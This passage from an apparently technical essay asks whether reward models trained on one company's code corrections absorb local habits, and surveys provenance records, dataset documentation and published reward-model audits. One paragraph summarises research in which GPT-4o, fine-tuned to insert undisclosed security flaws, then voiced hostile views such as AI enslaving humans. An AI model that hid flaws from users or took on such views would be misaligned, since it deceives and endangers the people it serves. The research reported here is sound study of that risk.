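If the company's engineers judge only code, one might expect their habits to affect only code. The formula for the best policy partly supports this, because it treats each prompt separately. A reward for long comments in Python has no effect on how the policy should answer a question about a rental contract.

The habit could still spread in two ways. First, the reward model might apply it to other kinds of text. A team that likes terse code could produce a reward model that favours terse answers to medical questions, since nothing in its data would limit the preference to code. Second, the policy itself might generalise the habit, because the same weights produce its code and its conversation, and an update that changes one can change the other.

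The best-known evidence that the effects of narrow training on code can spread to other behaviour comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. Neither the original GPT-4o nor a version trained on secure code did this.

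This shows that a model can generalise very broadly from a narrow set of coding examples, but the training was quite unlike learning from a team's preferences. The model learned by imitating demonstrations, with no comparisons and no reward model. The examples were also harmful, unlike a preference for a particular logging library. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect largely disappeared, although the code was the same. The model seems to have generalised from the apparent deception rather than from the code.

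Most house conventions involve nothing like deception, so there is little reason to expect them to make a model hostile. A team that routinely rejects security checks because they are tedious is more worrying, since its choices would reward code that puts users at risk without telling them. Milder effects outside code, such as a terser tone or assuming that the user can program, seem more likely than hostility in either case, but the insecure-code experiments provide no estimate of their size.

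## How to tell whether a reward model has learned local habits

A few hundred preference pairs can be enough to teach a model a habit, so a company that trains a reward model on its engineers' corrections needs a way to check for local habits. The corrections alone can't show which preferences are local, because engineers who share a habit produce the same labels as engineers who share an insight. Records of how each correction was made can help distinguish the two, and so can tests of the finished model. Some habits show up only when people at other organisations judge the same code.

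### What to record with each correction

Suppose an engineer replaces a standard logger with the in-house logging library. The logged correction doesn't show whether the engineer likes the library, whether the style guide demands it, or whether the draft came from a model that handles logging badly. A provenance record with six fields would help to separate these explanations:

| Field | Bias it can expose |
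|---|---|
| Role and seniority | Tastes of one kind of engineer, such as a senior developer's dislike of explanatory comments |
| Team | Habits that differ between teams in the same company |
| Repository | Preferences that suit one kind of task, such as heavy error checking in payment code |
| Style guide and its version | Edits that follow a house convention |
| Model that wrote the draft | Reactions to one model's typical faults |
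| Rule or personal judgement | Compliance that looks like preference |

The version of the style guide is useful because rules change on known dates. If engineers chose the library 50% of the time until the company made it compulsory, and 90% of the time from the following week, the rule is the likely cause. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* recommends looking for such sudden shifts around events like new labelling instructions or a change of model. Similarly, if new employees choose the library half the time in their first month and nearly always after a year, they learned the preference at the company, although they may also have discovered that the library is good.

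The model that wrote the draft matters because an engineer who deletes comments all day may be reacting to a model that writes too many. A reward model trained on those edits could push a policy that already writes few comments to write even fewer. People's beliefs about a model may also affect their choices. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming participants' beliefs about what an agent could do changed their preferences. Engineers might judge a draft more harshly if they think a weak model wrote it, though this is an extrapolation.

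A company can fill in most of these fields automatically from its version-control system and editor. Only the last one takes an engineer's time, and the company could ask for it on one edit in twenty. That field is probably the most informative and the least reliable, since someone who has followed a rule for ten years may sincerely call it their own judgement. In a small team, the role, repository and date are enough to identify a person, so the company would have to limit who can read the records.

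### Datasheets, data statements and CrowdWorkSheets

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheet for an electronic component, covering its purpose, composition, collection process and recommended uses. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), a datasheet's questions include who created the dataset, on whose behalf, and whether it is a sample of a larger set. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations refuse to register any training dataset without a datasheet.

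Data statements are more relevant to the problem of a single team. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed them partly because developers use data from some populations to build technology for others. The current template, which McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) set out in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, has a separate section on the annotators. The guide recommends starting the statement before collecting any data, saying explicitly when information is missing, and publishing the statement where possible, even if the data must stay private, as a company's code usually must.

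These documents mostly describe a dataset as a whole. The entry for the annotators might read "engineers at our company", which would warn outsiders that one employer supplied all the labels but wouldn't help anyone find out whether the payments team judges differently from the others. To find that out, the company needs the fields in the table for every label.

Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) designed *CrowdWorkSheets*, a framework for documenting annotation, including how developers define the task and select the annotators. They object to treating annotators as interchangeable, and give an example in which medical experts were more likely than other people to wrongly mark a text as stating a medical relation, because they already knew that the relation was true. Engineers could similarly mistake familiar code for clear code because they already know what its functions do. A company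 could check for this by comparing the judgments of reviewers who have worked in a repository with those of reviewers who haven't.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to use training data that is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, taking account of the setting in which people will use it. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring, as well as safety components of some regulated products. An ordinary coding assistant probably falls outside this scope, but a hiring tool built on the same model could fall within it. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of this duty to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 10 sets no minimum number of organisations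 or people for a dataset to count as representative enough.

### Why organisations count more than labels

A developer can't tell from one company's records, however detailed, how much the employer affects the labels, because the employer is the same in every record. Measuring that effect requires labels from other organisations, and the number of organisations usually matters more than the number of labels.

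As an invented example, suppose a developer wants to know what share of engineers across the industry would choose a program made of many short functions over one with a few long ones. The share varies between organisations, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the developer collects m labels from each of k organisations, the expected squared error of the estimate is

T²/k + s²/(km)

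Here T is the spread between organisations, and s is the noise in a single label, which is about 50 points when the choice is close to even. (Differences between engineers at the same organisation would add another term.)

With 10,000 labels from one organisation, the noise contributes an error of only half a point, but the total error is still about 15 points because the developer has sampled a single organisation. With 100 labels from each of 20 organisations, a fifth as many labels in total, the error is about 3.5 points.

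Survey statisticians describe the same problem with the design effect, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies to groups of raters:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

In this formula, n is the number of labels per group, and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same group. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the number of equally informative independent labels. In the paper's illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 each give one label. With a correlation of 0.1, their labels are as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. In the example of short functions, the correlation is 15²/50², or 0.09, so the 10,000 labels from one organisation are as informative as about 11 labels, each from a different organisation.

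These figures depend on T, the amount by which organisations differ. If T were only 1 point, both datasets would have an error of about 1.1 points, and the developer might as well use one organisation. Using a small, trained group is therefore justified only if T is small, but one team's labels contain no information about T. The correlation in the paper is also only illustrative, since nobody has directly measured it among RLHF annotators.

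Estimating T takes more than a handful of organisations. If five organisations showed a spread of 15 points, the true spread could plausibly be between 9 and 43. With 20 organisations, the range would narrow to between 11 and 22. These are 95% intervals and assume that organisations' preferences follow a bell curve. The organisations also have to resemble those that will use the model, since twenty start-ups founded by former colleagues could easily share a house style.

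### What existing audits can detect

A company might first try *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a published test of whether reward models can adapt to different preferences. Language models wrote four answers to the same question, varying five aspects of style, such as formality, conciseness and technicality. For each answer, a language model then wrote a new prompt that made that answer the best choice. In one case, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery and another for an explanation suitable for teenagers at a safety workshop. A reward model that adapts should give the highest score to a different answer for each prompt.

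Most of the 24 models Zhou and Li tested were not very good at picking the better answer. The best one picked it from a pair 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On maths and code, where all the answers were correct and only the style varied, it did so 66% of the time. No model picked the best of all four answers more than 49.3% of the time. The model with the best score on pairs changed its ranking of the four answers in 42% of cases when the prompt was reworded without changing its meaning.

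A reward model that keeps favouring a team's style after the user has asked for another would do badly on this test. But a low score doesn't show which style the model favours, or that the annotators were the cause. A model with local habits could also score well, because users rarely specify details such as which logging library they want. It could follow every stated preference and still favour the team's usual choice when the prompt leaves the decision open. Zhou and Li also relied on prompts and answers written by language models, and they didn't train a policy to see whether the scores predicted its behaviour.

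Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured which features a reward model rewards. They took two versions of a public reward model, one of which had also been trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were "target" features that the training was meant to encourage. The other 17 were "spoilers", such as eloquence, that a model might learn to reward by accident. The researchers then fitted an equation of the form

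reward = a + c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + error

Each t is 1 if the text has a feature and 0 if it doesn't, each c is the number of points the feature adds, and a varies with the prompt. Training on HH-RLHF raised the reward for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered it for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81.

A company could do the same before and after training on its engineers' corrections, with "uses the in-house library" as one of the features. If the reward for using the library rose from about zero to 2.20, the likely source would be the corrections rather than the underlying language model. Testing only the finished model would make the source harder to identify. The method has trouble separating features that always occur together. Revel and colleagues dropped features that overlapped too much with others, so if every fix also added the library, the company might get no separate estimate for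 the fix or the library.

Someone also has to think of the feature and decide whether it is a target or a spoiler. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic way to identify spoilers, and that different language models may label the same text differently. They also treat the choices in the dataset as correct, so they call it "alignment resistance" when the trained reward model scores the rejected answer higher, as it did in 26% of pairs. If one team had supplied the choices, this measure would rate a reward model that had learned all the team's habits as better aligned than one that had ignored them.

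Another approach is to audit the annotators. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before deciding how to combine those preferences. In the PRISM data, they found 683 cases in which the same participant had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these (20%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

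Inconsistency like this can skew the overall ratings. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent ones. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A company could cheaply check its own engineers by showing them some pairs twice, a few weeks apart. If they often chose differently the second time, part of any difference between their choices and outsiders' would be noise.

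But a team with a shared habit would pass this check. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency tests cannot detect people who interpret a criterion in their own way and stick to it. If everyone on a team takes "maintainable" to mean "uses our libraries", their answers will be consistent.

Filtering out inconsistent annotators could strengthen a local habit in the data. Suppose four fifths of the engineers always choose the logging library and the rest choose at random. The library then wins 90% of the time, but if the company drops the inconsistent fifth, it wins every time. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether this kind of filtering improves reward models. To find differences in interpretation, they recommend interviewing annotators and testing statistically whether different groups respond differently to the same item. Those tests can detect a company-wide habit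 only if the groups come from more than one company.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit of the trained policy. It hypothesises that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. The planned test uses 200 prompts, a quarter of them neutral, to check whether a model offers such validation mainly when users are distressed. The paper reports no results, and its pilot is meant to validate the measurements rather than identify a cause. Tracing a pattern to the raters would take records of individual raters or a controlled experiment. Similarly, if a policy adds too many error checks to code, the company can measure the excess, but it can't tell from the programs alone whether its engineers' choices caused it.

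### An experiment across organisations

The most direct test would have engineers at several organisations judge the same pairs of programs. Because everyone would see the same pairs, differences in tasks couldn't explain differences in their choices. The researchers would then take four steps:

1. Train one reward model on each organisation's choices, using the same base model, the same settings and the same number of labels.
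2. Test each reward model on new pairs, against the choices of the engineers who trained it, of their colleagues who supplied no training labels, and of engineers at every other organisation.
3. Train one policy against each reward model, starting from the same language model and using the same penalty.
4. Have engineers at all the organisations compare the policies' programs without knowing which policy wrote which.

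The test on colleagues matters because a reward model normally loses some accuracy on any new person, as OpenAI found with its held-out groups of labelers. If a model scored 72% on the engineers who supplied its data, 70% on their colleagues and 69% at other organisations, the employer would hardly matter. If it scored 60% at other organisations, the ten-point drop from colleagues would be evidence of local bias. Repeating each training run with different random seeds would show how much of the gap was chance.

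The policies need a separate test because training can strengthen or weaken a bias in the reward model.

Two additions would help distinguish between the four positions. The researchers could train a reward model on an equal mix of all the organisations' labels, without increasing the total number of labels. They could also correct each organisation's reward model with a few hundred labels from some of the others, then test it at organisations that had supplied no labels for either training or correcting it.

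| Result | Position it would favour |
|---|---|
| Reward models predict other organisations' choices about as well as those of new colleagues, and outside judges rate all the policies about equally | A small, trained group is enough |
| Accuracy falls clearly at other organisations, outside judges mark the policies down, and correction barely helps | The team's biases come with its data |
| Accuracy falls, but correction removes most of the loss even at organisations that supplied no labels | The biases can be corrected |
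| Each organisation's engineers clearly prefer the policy trained on their own choices to the one trained on the mix | The reward should stay specific to the team |

The answer could differ for correctness, security and readability, so the researchers should report each separately. An overall average might hide a large disagreement about readability if there is almost complete agreement about bugs.

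Ten organisations would provide 90 combinations of a home organisation and an outside one, but one unusual organisation would affect 18 of them. The margin of error therefore has to reflect ten organisations, not 90 independent results. If each organisation labelled 2,000 training pairs once and had three engineers judge each of 300 test pairs, there would be 29,000 judgements in total. At 7.8 minutes each, the average in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, they would take about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years for one person, not including the time needed to compare the policies. A large company could afford this, and so could a group of smaller ones.

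Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than cost. Companies are unlikely to show their code to engineers elsewhere, so the pairs would have to come from public projects or from programs written for the experiment. That would leave in-house libraries out of the comparison, so the results could understate how much local habits matter in real corrections. The researchers could also train reward models on each company's private correction logs and share only the models' scores on the public pairs. But the companies' logs would cover different tasks, so a fall in accuracy could come from unfamiliar code as well as different preferences.
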